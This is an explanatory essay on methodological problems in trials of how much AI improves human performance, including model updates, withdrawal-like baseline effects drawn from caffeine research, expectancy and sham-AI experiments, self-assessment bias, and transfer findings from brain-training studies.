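Two trials of the same model can get different results because the participants in one were better at using AI. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested measuring this skill at recruitment, balancing the groups on it, adjusting for it in the analysis, or training everyone at the start. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, discusses giving the training to both groups, even though one of them won't be allowed to use the AI. If only the AI group were trained, the measured uplift would include the effect of any general tips in the training, such as how to break down a problem.

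Training also changes what a trial estimates. A trial with untrained people estimates what AI does for the public now, while a trial with trained people comes closer to what it might do once the public has learned to use it as well as they do. One expert complained that safety studies often conflate the two.

The model can change too. Paskov and colleagues consider this the most AI-specific of the nine problems, since drug manufacturers don't normally alter a pill during a trial. One expert noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version could not be recovered. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in their participation, the trial still gives a fair estimate, but of a changing system. If some people finish before the update and others start after it, the average mixes two treatments. Researchers want companies to label versions clearly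 and keep one available for the length of a study. That requires the companies' cooperation, and a fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear.

The comparison can change from one study to the next. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the previous one and finds 4 points of uplift every time. After five releases, the total uplift over the original model would be 20 points, although no single study found a large effect. One expert called this a "boiling frog" problem. Using the same comparison in every study, such as work with no AI, would reveal the total.

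But working without any AI is becoming unusual. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) surveyed software engineers, and most reported signs of habitual use. METR (2026), a research organisation that runs trials with software developers, found that a growing number decline to take part, or hold back some tasks, because they don't want to work without AI. People who join a "no AI" group may be losing a tool they use every day.

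### The same problem in caffeine research

Caffeine researchers have argued for decades about what to give the comparison group. In a typical trial, volunteers skip their morning coffee and then receive either caffeine or a placebo, without knowing which. Most of them drink coffee every day, so they may be tired and headachy from going without. Suppose they normally score 100, fall to 94 after a night without caffeine and return to 100 after a dose. The trial would show a benefit of 6 points, although the caffeine only restored their normal score. James (2005), in *Caffeine-induced enhancement of cognitive performance*, argued that a placebo doesn't prevent this mistake, because the people who receive it are in withdrawal.

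James and Rogers (2005), in *Effects of caffeine on performance and mood*, reviewed three ways around the problem. Researchers can compare habitual consumers with people who consume little or none, let people have caffeine before the trial, or have habitual consumers abstain for a long time. James and Rogers considered only long abstinence unambiguous, and concluded that caffeine's apparent benefits were "almost wholly attributable" to the reversal of withdrawal.

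Other researchers disagreed. *Effects of caffeine in non-withdrawn volunteers* (2005) reports that caffeine improved mood and performance in people who were not in withdrawal. A 2007 study, *Effects of repeated doses of caffeine on performance and alertness*, found that a night without caffeine had no effect, but that vigilance improved after a dose. Neither study had participants abstain for long, so James and Rogers would not have to accept either as decisive.

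More recent evidence suggests that withdrawal affects some abilities and not others. Pitsikas, Nguyen and Blokland (2026), in *Should Coffee Consumers Not Have Their Habitual Morning Coffee*, tested 30 regular coffee drinkers with and without their morning coffee. Going without slowed their reactions from 168 to 195 milliseconds on a task with two possible responses, but had no detectable effect on memory or executive function. In another experiment, *Effects of Caffeine and Acute Aerobic Exercise on Working Memory*, twelve hours without caffeine increased withdrawal symptoms but did not lower working-memory scores. "Almost wholly" therefore looks too strong as a general rule, though only 6 of the 63 studies in *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1*, a 2026 review of research on caffeine and brain activity, examined the issue directly.

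### Are habitual AI users in withdrawal?

Suppose habitual AI users score 80 with AI and 60 when a trial takes it away, but would have scored 66 without it if they had never started using it. The trial would measure an uplift of 20 points. Of these, 14 are a gain over never having used AI, and the other 6 arise because the users had come to rely on it. All 20 points matter to an employer considering a ban on AI, but only the 14 show how much more capable AI has made people.

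Withdrawal can't explain all of AI's apparent benefit, as James and Rogers thought it nearly could for caffeine, because an AI system can supply knowledge that its user never had. There is little evidence so far on how large the withdrawal penalty is.

The best evidence for a penalty comes from the study by Oh and colleagues, in which ten people, mostly students in South Korea, kept diaries while they went without chatbots. They postponed tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and found web searches more work than they expected. One stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to a professor. If people in a comparison group behaved like this, their scores would fall and the AI's uplift would look larger than it should. But the researchers selected heavy users, gave them no tests and had no group of non-users. METR also describes a bias in the opposite direction, because developers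 who hold back the tasks where AI helps most make its uplift look smaller.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a natural test of losing access to AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises an analysis of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, and an improvement among the less experienced. This is weak evidence against a large penalty. *AI and jobs* (2025) points out that the ban was short, and that some programmers may have got round it or never used ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, so nobody had relied on it for long.

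A call-centre study mentioned in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that workers were faster during AI outages than before they had AI. Any penalty was evidently smaller than their gains in the meantime, though some of those gains may have come from ordinary job experience.

A trial could measure the penalty for losing AI by recruiting habitual users and non-users, then randomly assigning people in each group to work with or without AI. Rogers, Heatherley and colleagues used a similar approach for caffeine in *Faster but not smarter*, with 212 medium-to-high consumers and 157 people who consumed little or none. If there is a penalty, habitual users without AI should do worse than similar non-users without it. A larger uplift among habitual users would not be enough to show this penalty, because they may simply be better at using AI.

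It is hard to find "similar" non-users. In the coffee study, regular drinkers were slower than the others on the two-response task even after their coffee (168 milliseconds compared with 134), so the groups probably differed in other ways too. Exam results from before people took up AI would help, if researchers could get them.

Researchers would also need a good measure of prior AI use. Coffee drinks from similar shops can differ eight- or ninefold in caffeine, according to the *International society of sports nutrition position stand*, so counting cups is unreliable. Counting minutes with a chatbot may be no better, since an hour spent checking grammar is different from an hour spent handing over whole assignments. Researchers could use a questionnaire to ask people how long they have used AI, how often and for which tasks, then check some of the answers against account records.

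Another design recruits only habitual users, randomly assigns them to different lengths of abstinence, and then tests everyone without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, showed that this is feasible. They paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for one day or two weeks, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. Of the 306 people assigned to two weeks, 214 completed the final survey and fully complied. The longer break had no detectable effect on hours worked, but the researchers did not test how well anyone could think or work. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, but the reduction did not vary with daily minutes of use, which is a good reason to record both.

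If a test were added, higher scores after two weeks than after one day would suggest that part of the penalty is temporary, but the improvement could also come from two weeks of practice at working without AI. Equal scores could mean that there is no penalty, or that it lasts longer than two weeks.

The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* includes thinking tasks at five laboratory visits, spread over normal use, two periods with AI blocked, and a return to normal use. If everyone follows the same order, practice effects could hide a decline in performance during the blocked periods, so the study would need a group that keeps access to AI throughout. Zhao and colleagues expect abstinence experiments to become increasingly necessary as the number of non-users shrinks.

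## How much of a gain comes from expecting one?

Even with the right comparison group, the nursing students know whether they have AI. Those who have it may work harder because they expect to do well, and those who don't may give up sooner because they think they are at a disadvantage. An *expectancy effect* is a change in performance, or in reported performance, caused by what a person believes an aid will do.

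Drug researchers deal with this by *blinding*, which means they hand out identical pills and tell nobody which ones contain the drug. Nobody can do the same with a chatbot, because a student who types a question and gets a fluent answer knows she has an AI, and a student given a fake chatbot with useless answers would notice within a minute. The experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues could offer only partial remedies, such as hiding from the graders which group each answer came from. That stops the graders' expectations from affecting the scores, but the participants' expectations can still affect them.

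### How a belief could change a score

Expecting a gain from AI can change how a student uses what she knows, though it can't supply a formula she never learned. She may concentrate harder, or persist with a problem she would otherwise have abandoned. She may also change her strategy, for instance by accepting the AI's answers unchecked because she has heard that it is excellent. That could lower her score. Or she may work exactly as before and only describe the result differently.

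Belief alone sometimes seems to raise scores. *Mental Training for Better Achievement* (Fuhr and Werle, 2018) mentions an experiment in which people did better on a knowledge test after being told that they had received the correct answers subliminally. Perhaps they became more willing to trust their hunches.

The timing of the belief's effect also matters. If the student practises more carefully because she expects AI practice to work, she learns more and her retained gain is real. But if she only tries harder on the final test, because she thinks she ought to have improved, her score is weak evidence of what the practice taught her.

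*Cognitive Flexibility Training* suggests that something like this may have happened in its own trial with older adults. The researchers had written in the information booklet that they hoped training would help, and most participants assumed they were in the experimental group. The booklet may have led people to put extra effort into the final tests. If both groups did so, both would improve, and a reader who looked only at the before-and-after scores would credit the training.

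### Why an active comparison group is not enough

Boot and colleagues argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that giving the comparison group another activity, as the better brain-training trials do, is not enough to control for expectation. People who do demanding memory exercises may expect their memory to improve, while people who do crosswords may not. The trial then cannot separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of the expectation. An active comparison group solves this problem only if it expects the same improvement as the group under study, and few trials had checked whether it did. Boot and colleagues made the same criticism of research on education and mental health.

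In *The early effects of external and internal strategies on working memory updating*, people who were about to train with a memory strategy expected more improvement than the active comparison group did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (calculated from the published test statistic). This was probably because the researchers had just explained the strategy to them. When the researchers asked about individual tests, however, expectations differed reliably only for the task that people would be practising, so a single general question about expectations can mislead.

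Expectations can also favour the comparison group. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviews trials from 2016 to 2018 with healthy older adults and identifies only four that measured expectations. In one, by Souders and colleagues, participants expected more from the comparison group's puzzle games than from the training games. The training group still improved more on a memory test that resembled its game. Expectation can't explain that result and may have made the difference look smaller than it was.

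Matching expectations in an AI trial would be harder because few people expect as much from a textbook as from a chatbot. Giving the comparison group a different chatbot would bring expectations closer, but the trial would then compare two chatbots rather than a chatbot and a textbook.

Popular Science's *The Major Flaw In Brain Training Studies* (2013) quotes the remedies Boot and colleagues proposed for this problem. Researchers can ask participants what they expect, choose outcomes that expectations are unlikely to affect, or manipulate the expectations directly and see what happens.

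### Two flyers and a rigged test

In *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016), Foroughi and colleagues manipulated expectations by recruiting participants with two different flyers. The first advertised "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and cited numerous studies showing that memory training could raise fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The second offered course credit and did not mention the study's purpose. Everyone did the same hour of training and took intelligence tests before it and the next day. People who had answered the first flyer gained the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, according to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?* The others did not improve, according to George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*.

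An hour of practice is unlikely to make anyone that much more intelligent, so expectation is a natural explanation. This is worrying because 17 of 19 earlier studies had recruited people suggestively. Still, Foroughi was right to say that the result did not invalidate previous work. In a randomised trial, both groups are recruited with the same suggestive flyer. The flyer biases the difference between the groups only if one group then finds its activity more convincing, which is the problem that Boot and colleagues described.

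One weakness of the experiment is that people chose which flyer to answer. Someone who responds to an advertisement for cognitive enhancement may be keener to do well on an intelligence test than someone who needs course credit, regardless of what either expects from the training. Each group also had only 25 people. By the simple formula for two groups, that gives 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations (12 IQ points) or larger. Effects found in trials this small tend to be overestimates.

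Later results are mixed. Goncalves (2026) lists eight publications that found expectancy effects in cognitive training and six that did not, including one by Vodyanyk and colleagues (2021). This count ignores the size and quality of the studies, but it shows that the flyer result is not easy to reproduce reliably. *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement* (2020) reports a large randomised trial in which people knew that their training was a placebo. The training had no effect on their scores or on how well they felt they had done. This trial tests a narrower idea, because people may not expect much from training they know is a placebo.

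The most thorough attempt is by Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation effects in working memory training*. Most earlier experiments had only told people what to expect, often before a single short session. Parong and colleagues randomly assigned people to memory training or a trivia game, and separately told them that it would raise or lower their performance. After ten 20-minute sessions, everyone took a test that was secretly easier than the first one for people who expected to improve and harder for the rest, so that the prediction seemed to come true for both groups. Everyone then did ten more sessions before taking the real tests.

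The attempt to shift people's expectations worked, though less well than intended. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, people who had heard good things about the training averaged 5.2, while those who had heard bad things averaged 4.1, which is close to neutral rather than pessimistic. Across ten tests, people with positive expectations did better, whichever activity they had practised. Memory training also helped, and there was no sign that its benefit depended on what people expected, so expectations don't seem to account for it.

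A week later, after the researchers had revealed the deception, the training effect was still detectable and the expectation effect was not. Because the revelation and the week without practice coincided, either could explain why the expectation effect was no longer detectable. This is roughly what we would expect if belief had made people try harder on the first set of tests without teaching them anything. But the experiment can't show whether any extra effort came during practice or testing.

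The evidence for any expectation effect is also weaker than it looks. The published *p*-value of 0.044 counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided calculation gives about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The analysis also covers only 125 of the 263 people recruited, because the rest dropped out or were excluded. An expectation effect on cognitive tests is plausible, but nobody has yet measured its size precisely.

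### Telling people one thing and giving them another

A *balanced placebo design* separates belief from treatment by varying them independently. Half the people who get the drug hear that it is the drug, and half hear that it is a placebo. The researchers divide the people who get the placebo in the same way. With invented test scores, the result might look like this:

| | Gets the drug | Gets a placebo |
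|---|---|---|
| **Told it is the drug** | 70 | 64 |
| **Told it is a placebo** | 66 | 62 |

The drug adds 6 points for people who think they took it and 4 for people who don't. Believing they took it adds 4 points for people who did and 2 for people who didn't. An ordinary user, who takes the drug and knows it, scores 8 points more than someone who neither took it nor thinks they did. A conventional blinded trial, in which everyone is unsure what they took, would probably find a benefit of about 5 points.

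Cropsey and colleagues (2017) tested college students in all four cells with Adderall, an amphetamine-based stimulant, to measure how much of its apparent benefit was a placebo effect. Looby and Earleywine (2011) tested belief alone by giving students a placebo and leading them to expect methylphenidate (Ritalin). The students felt more stimulated but did no better on cognitive tests. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of 130 medical studies in which placebos likewise mostly changed what people reported and had little effect on objective measures.

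The design can be used without a pill. Fuhr and Werle used it with 103 students, who listened to 20 minutes of mental training or a philosophy lecture, and varied what they told the students about the recording. A version for AI could present an AI's written hints as a human tutor's, and a tutor's as an AI's. Disguising a live conversation with a chatbot would be much harder, because a chatbot replies faster than a tutor can type.

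### What happens when the AI is a sham

Several research teams have tested one cell of the design for AI, in which people believe they have AI help but get none. The teams tell participants that an AI is working in the background, where participants can't easily check on it.

In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, 255 people solved 20 word puzzles. Some heard that an AI would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes, others that it would read their stress levels through a webcam, and a comparison group that nothing would adapt. Everyone got the same puzzles. People who heard about the mistake-tracking AI expected to do better than the comparison group, and afterwards they believed that they had. They solved 71.1 percent of the puzzles, the webcam group 67.6 percent, and the comparison group 70.6 percent. Neither AI group differed reliably from the comparison group.

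In the second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles in the webcam-story condition and 40 in the no-help condition. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 in both conditions, but still rated their performance with the AI more highly.

People who expected the biggest advantage from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for an effect on performance. But nobody assigned people to strong or weak belief. The average effect was also close to zero, so if belief helped the people who expected the most, something else must have held back the others.

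Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, did report better performance with a sham AI. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then said which of two letters it was. They did 200 trials with the AI supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress levels and 200 with it supposedly switched off. They were slightly faster when it was supposedly on (604 milliseconds compared with 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1 percent compared with 89.4).

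There are good reasons to doubt this result. The difference in speed was only 0.12 standard deviations, which would ordinarily be hard to distinguish from chance with the 58 people in that analysis. It looked reliable because the statistical model drew on more than 22,000 responses and allowed people to differ in their usual speed, but not in how they reacted to the sham AI. The improvement from ordinary practice between the first and second halves was about three times as large. Only 27 of 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI. If belief had caused the effect, it should have been larger among them, but it was not.

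Kloft and colleagues' more convincing finding is that the half of participants who read that the AI made performance worse and increased stress still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, all of whom read the negative description, some had to pass a comprehension check before continuing. They no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. Researchers therefore can't rely on a cautious introduction to remove optimism in an AI trial.

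von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried the same trick with an ordinary computer mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets of different sizes and distances under three descriptions: a plain mouse, a mouse with predictive AI, and a mouse with AI that read signals from their body. Their expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their performance on a combined measure of speed and accuracy was almost identical, at 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second. They did not rate the AI versions as less work or easier to use. In interviews, though, most said they had noticed some kind of AI support, and some described the mouse as smoother or faster.

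People clicking on targets have little room to change strategy, and a sham AI gives them nothing to check or copy. A real chatbot gives people many more ways to act on what they believe about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families, and to a web page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. This is close to a balanced placebo design, except that everybody had an AI.

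Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for people who had read an understated one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of their work varied with the model they actually used, and the description made no detectable difference.

That null result doesn't rule out a fairly large effect. The published figures imply that moving from an understated to an exaggerated description changed quality by about 0.28 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8. The scores were also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work and agreed only weakly with human raters, though the raters agreed no better with one another.

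The description may also have changed how people worked. On the last task, making up funny acronyms, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were nearly twice as close to the model's wording. If people contribute less when they think highly of an AI, that belief could lower their retained gain without changing their assisted score. However, none of the strongest models were oversold and none of the weakest were undersold, so some of the difference in behaviour may come from the models.

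### Should a trial remove expectation or include it?

Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between treating expectation as a confound and treating it as integral to realistic AI use. The argument for removing its effect is strongest when the claim is about the model. Suppose a trial finds 15 points of uplift, and 5 of them come from the model's reputation. An equally capable but less famous rival would look worse, and the same model might look worse next year if public opinion turned against it. For ratings of AI systems, Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's name or measuring what users expect.

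The argument for leaving expectations in a trial is that people outside a laboratory know when they are using a chatbot. A hospital that gives its nurses an AI system also gets whatever enthusiasm, complacency or anxiety comes with it, so a trial that removed these reactions would estimate an effect that no hospital would see. This is the better argument when someone is deciding whether to adopt a tool, as long as expectations in the trial resemble those outside it. They may differ if participants volunteered because they were excited about AI or if the consent form promised large benefits.

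Either way, it helps to know what people expected. Researchers could ask before assigning anyone to a group, so that the answer doesn't depend on the assignment: "How well would you do on this test after a month with the AI, and how well without it?" They shouldn't simply subtract the expected gain from the measured one, because people's predictions may be accurate. In the first word-puzzle experiment, people who expected to do well did solve more puzzles, perhaps because they knew they were good at them. Researchers should also ask again later, since beliefs can change during a trial, as they did among novices in laboratory studies of AI.

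### Can people tell what they have learned?

Some researchers skip the test and ask people afterwards whether AI made them better. The sham-AI experiments give a reason for caution, since people reported benefits from systems that did nothing. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* describes an older finding by Pratkanis and colleagues that people thought they had improved in the way they expected to, but objective measures did not show that improvement. Pratkanis and colleagues called this an *illusory placebo effect*.

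Real help can also lead people to overestimate what they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015), some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although looking up zips was very unlikely to have taught them about those subjects. The researchers concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. The experiments measured self-ratings, so they don't show that searching made anyone less knowledgeable.

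*AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested instead whether people know how well they did *with* the aid. In the study, 246 people used an AI system to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a reference population that had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their own scores. The reference population was not a randomised comparison group, so the 3-point difference is only a rough estimate of uplift. The overestimate doesn't depend on that comparison, because it is the difference between each person's estimated and actual scores.

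Feeling capable was also only weakly related to performing well in the study by Morabito and colleagues. People who did better work gained slightly more confidence in their ability to work with the AI (a correlation of 0.21). How much participants changed their opinion of the model had no detectable relation to the quality of their work and depended much more on whether the model had met their expectations. Software developers have even misjudged whether AI made them faster, which should be easier to notice than a change in skill.

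Survey questions about retained gain are even harder to answer, because respondents have to compare their unassisted performance after a month of using AI with what it would have been after a month of practice without it. A nursing student who has used AI all month may have seen neither performance. She remembers how well she did with AI, and has to guess how much she contributed and how she would otherwise have spent the month.

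Surveying both groups cancels out the error only if both overestimate their ability by the same amount. But using an aid may inflate people's estimates, as it did in the search experiments. In the earlier nursing example, students who practised with AI scored 52 on the test without it, and students who practised alone scored 60. If the first group guessed 20 points too high and the second only 5, their guesses would average 72 and 65. The school would conclude that AI practice had raised unassisted skill by 7 points, when it had lowered it by 8.

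## Does practice on one task improve others?

To find out what a month with AI has taught the nursing student, her school could test her rather than ask her. If the test repeats the drip problems she practised, a good score may show only that she remembers them. The school presumably also wants to know whether she can solve new drip problems, calculate other kinds of dose, and do both on a ward. Psychologists call improvement on tasks that are much like the practised one *near transfer*, and improvement on tasks that differ in content or setting *far transfer*. They have argued for more than a century about how often far transfer happens.

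### Shared elements

Schools around 1900 claimed that their exercises strengthened general powers such as attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this claim with a task similar to proofreading. Five people practised marking every word that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after this practice, they marked words containing other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every capital A on a sheet of 500 capitals.

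Participants became considerably better at the practised task, but only part of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose most for the pairs *s*–*p* and *e*–*r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair, on pages laid out like the practice pages. A participant called W., probably Woodworth himself, spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs and became 30 percent faster, with half as many errors. When W. then marked other parts of speech, the time fell only from about 43 minutes to 41, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

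In an early check for practice effects, eight other people took three of the tests twice with no training in between. They were faster the second time but missed more targets (78 in total, up from 58), so it is unclear whether they improved.

Thorndike and Woodworth explained their results by *identical elements*. Practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share components, such as a letter to look for, the width of a column or a habit of eye movement. Shared elements can also be more abstract. In a companion experiment on estimating areas, one participant noticed a consistent error in their guesses about rectangles and corrected for it with other shapes too.

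The experiments were rough, as Thorndike and Woodworth admitted. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact, because any two tasks have something in common and a researcher can nearly always find a shared element to explain a success. It makes a prediction only if someone lists each task's elements before testing. Drip rates and tablet doses both require unit conversion, but only drip rates require the number of drops per millilitre. Practice with drips should therefore help the nursing student with the conversions in a tablet problem, but with little else.

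### How far is far transfer?

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, blamed the long argument on researchers who compared very different kinds of transfer. They proposed nine dimensions for describing it. Three concern what a person transfers: whether the skill is a fixed routine or a general principle, whether the improvement is in speed, quality or approach, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six describe how far the new situation is from the old one. The nursing student's skill with drip rates could be near or far on each of them:

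| What changes | A near test | A far test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Another drip | Fuel flowing to an engine |
| Place | The same classroom | A hospital ward |
| Time | The same afternoon | A year later |
| Purpose | Another exercise | Treating a patient |
| Company | Alone, as in practice | With a doctor and an anxious relative |
| Format | A written question | A spoken instruction |

Repeating the same written problem a year later tests transfer only across time, whereas the engine problem that afternoon tests it only across subjects. A student could easily pass one and fail the other. The demands on her memory matter too. In an exam headed "Drip rates", she can see from the heading which formula to use, but on a ward she has to recognise for herself that a drip-rate calculation is needed. Children also seemed to learn to choose the right procedure from mixed practice in mathematics.

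Researchers who disagree about transfer may be studying different distances between the practiced task and the tested one. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes some researchers who find transfer very hard to demonstrate and others who think it is everywhere if one knows where to look. Barnett and Ceci concluded that it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Their caution about averages is fair, but an average would still be informative if well-designed studies at many distances all found effects near zero.

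### Can memory training improve reasoning?

Brain-training research has tested far transfer more than any other field has. Its most famous exercise is the *dual n-back* task, in which a person watches squares appear around a screen while listening to a series of letters. At each step, the person says whether the square's position or the letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. As people improve, the program raises *n*.

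The exercise clearly strains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. It was reasonable to think that training on it might also improve fluid intelligence. *Enhancing Intelligence* explains that working memory and reasoning both depend on how many items, and relationships between them, a person can keep in mind. If training raised that limit, reasoning should improve even on tests that look nothing like the exercise.

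Jaeggi and colleagues reported such an improvement in 2008. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, for about 25 minutes a day. They then scored higher on reasoning tests than comparison groups that had not trained, and training accounted for 7 percent of the variation in scores. The gains were larger with more days of training, which looked like a real effect. However, the 8-day group took a different reasoning test from the others, so the difference in tests might explain part of that pattern.

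The comparison groups also did nothing between the two tests, so the improvement may not have come from the n-back practice itself.

Redick and colleagues (2013) added an active comparison group. Some young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, some did 20 sessions of a visual search task that also became harder as they improved, and some did neither. Everyone took several tests of each ability, including reasoning and working memory. People improved at whichever task they practised, but n-back training did not raise scores on any of these tests. Another trial published that year, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, had a similar design but used a task of tracking moving objects instead of visual search. People kept their skill at the trained task for at least six months, but the training did not improve other abilities.

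*Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) reported the same result with 57 people aged 30 to 60, half of whom practised speed exercises instead. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.75 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The other two trials were also small.

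Owen and colleagues (2010) ran a large online experiment with 11,430 participants. For six weeks, one group practised reasoning and planning tasks, another practised a wider mix that included memory and attention, and a comparison group looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at every task they practised, but the researchers found no transfer to untrained tasks, even closely related ones. Critics objected that sessions could be as short as ten minutes and that nobody supervised them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about casual brain training than about intensive courses.

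### What the reviews found, and how defenders replied

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training. Training improved performance on other working-memory tasks, but it did not convincingly improve reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some activity. If people reason better because they can hold more in mind, the studies with the biggest memory gains should also have the biggest reasoning gains, but they found no relationship between the two.

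Sala and Gobet (2019) reviewed several kinds of training, including music, chess and working memory, and found minimal effects on general ability. Differences in study design and statistical artefacts accounted for most of the disagreement between studies. This partly answers Barnett and Ceci's objection to averages, because it suggests that few large effects were hidden among the small ones.

Almost 70 scientists signed an open letter in 2014 disputing the evidence for brain training, and more than 100 signed a reply (Thomson, New Scientist, 2026). Simons and colleagues (2016) then reviewed the studies that defenders of brain training had cited. They found plenty of evidence that people improve on the tasks they practise, less evidence that they improve on similar tasks, and little that they improve on distantly related ones or in everyday life.

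In defense of training, *How to Build Better Memory Training Games* suggests that results vary because studies use different training schedules, tests and kinds of people. That could be true, but it would be more persuasive if someone predicted which schedule would work for whom and then found the effect.

Another reply is that an active comparison task, such as visual search, may also improve reasoning, and comparing it with n-back would then hide the benefit of both. But this can't explain the two 2013 trials, because each also had a group that did no training, and the n-back group did no better than that group.

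Au and colleagues (2015) offer the best reply. They pooled 20 studies of n-back training and found an improvement in reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations. They also reported that active comparison groups had not improved more than passive ones. If so, expectation is probably not the main reason studies with active groups find smaller gains. Those studies may be better designed in other ways, or journals may have been more willing to publish small, exciting results from weaker designs. Even if the estimate of 0.24 is accurate, the effect is small, and a few puzzle-solving habits might produce it without any change in general ability.

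### The ACTIVE trial

ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) is the largest trial of cognitive training in healthy older people. In 1998 and 1999, researchers in six US metropolitan areas recruited 2,832 volunteers with an average age of 74 and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups had ten training sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks, and the fourth had no contact with the trainers.

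The memory group learned techniques for recalling lists and stories, such as sorting words into categories or forming mental images. The reasoning group learned to find patterns in series of letters or numbers and in everyday material such as travel timetables. The speed group practised identifying an object in the middle of a computer screen while locating another near the edge. The images disappeared faster as people improved.

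Each training group served as an active comparison for the other two, because all three had similar amounts of practice and company. These are the effects immediately after training, relative to the group with no contact, with positive numbers meaning better performance:

| | Memory tests | Reasoning tests | Speed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory training** | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| **Reasoning training** | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
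| **Speed training** | −0.01 | −0.03 | 1.46 |

The researchers divided the gains by the variation within each person's scores, which usually gives larger numbers than *d*. Whatever the scale, people improved only at what they had practised. Practice effects were also common. On the reasoning tests, 74 percent of people trained in reasoning improved reliably, but so did 39 percent of untrained people.

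Some of the benefits lasted ten years. Rebok, Ball and colleagues (2014), in *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial*, found effects of 0.23 for reasoning training on reasoning and 0.66 for speed training on speed. The effect of memory training on memory had shrunk to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Only 44 percent of participants remained in the study, but attrition was similar in all groups, and analyses that accounted for the missing participants gave the same results.

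A lasting advantage does not necessarily mean slower ageing. If training adds 5 points and everyone then loses 1 point a year, trained people stay 5 points ahead while declining just as fast. Jones, Marsiske and colleagues (2013), in *The ACTIVE Cognitive Training Interventions and Trajectories of Performance Among Older Adults*, distinguished a lasting advantage from slower decline over five years. Reasoning training appeared to slow age-related change, but memory and speed training did not.

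The evidence for far transfer comes mainly from people's reports about daily life. After ten years, people in all three training groups reported less difficulty with tasks such as cooking, shopping and managing money. Memory training had the largest effect (0.48, compared with 0.38 for reasoning and 0.36 for speed), which is odd because the memory group no longer had better memories than the comparison group. None of the training made a detectable difference when researchers had people perform everyday tasks, such as finding information on a medicine label. The self-reports might reflect some benefit that the tests missed, but expectation is at least as good an explanation, because the comparison group had no training that could lead them to expect improvement.

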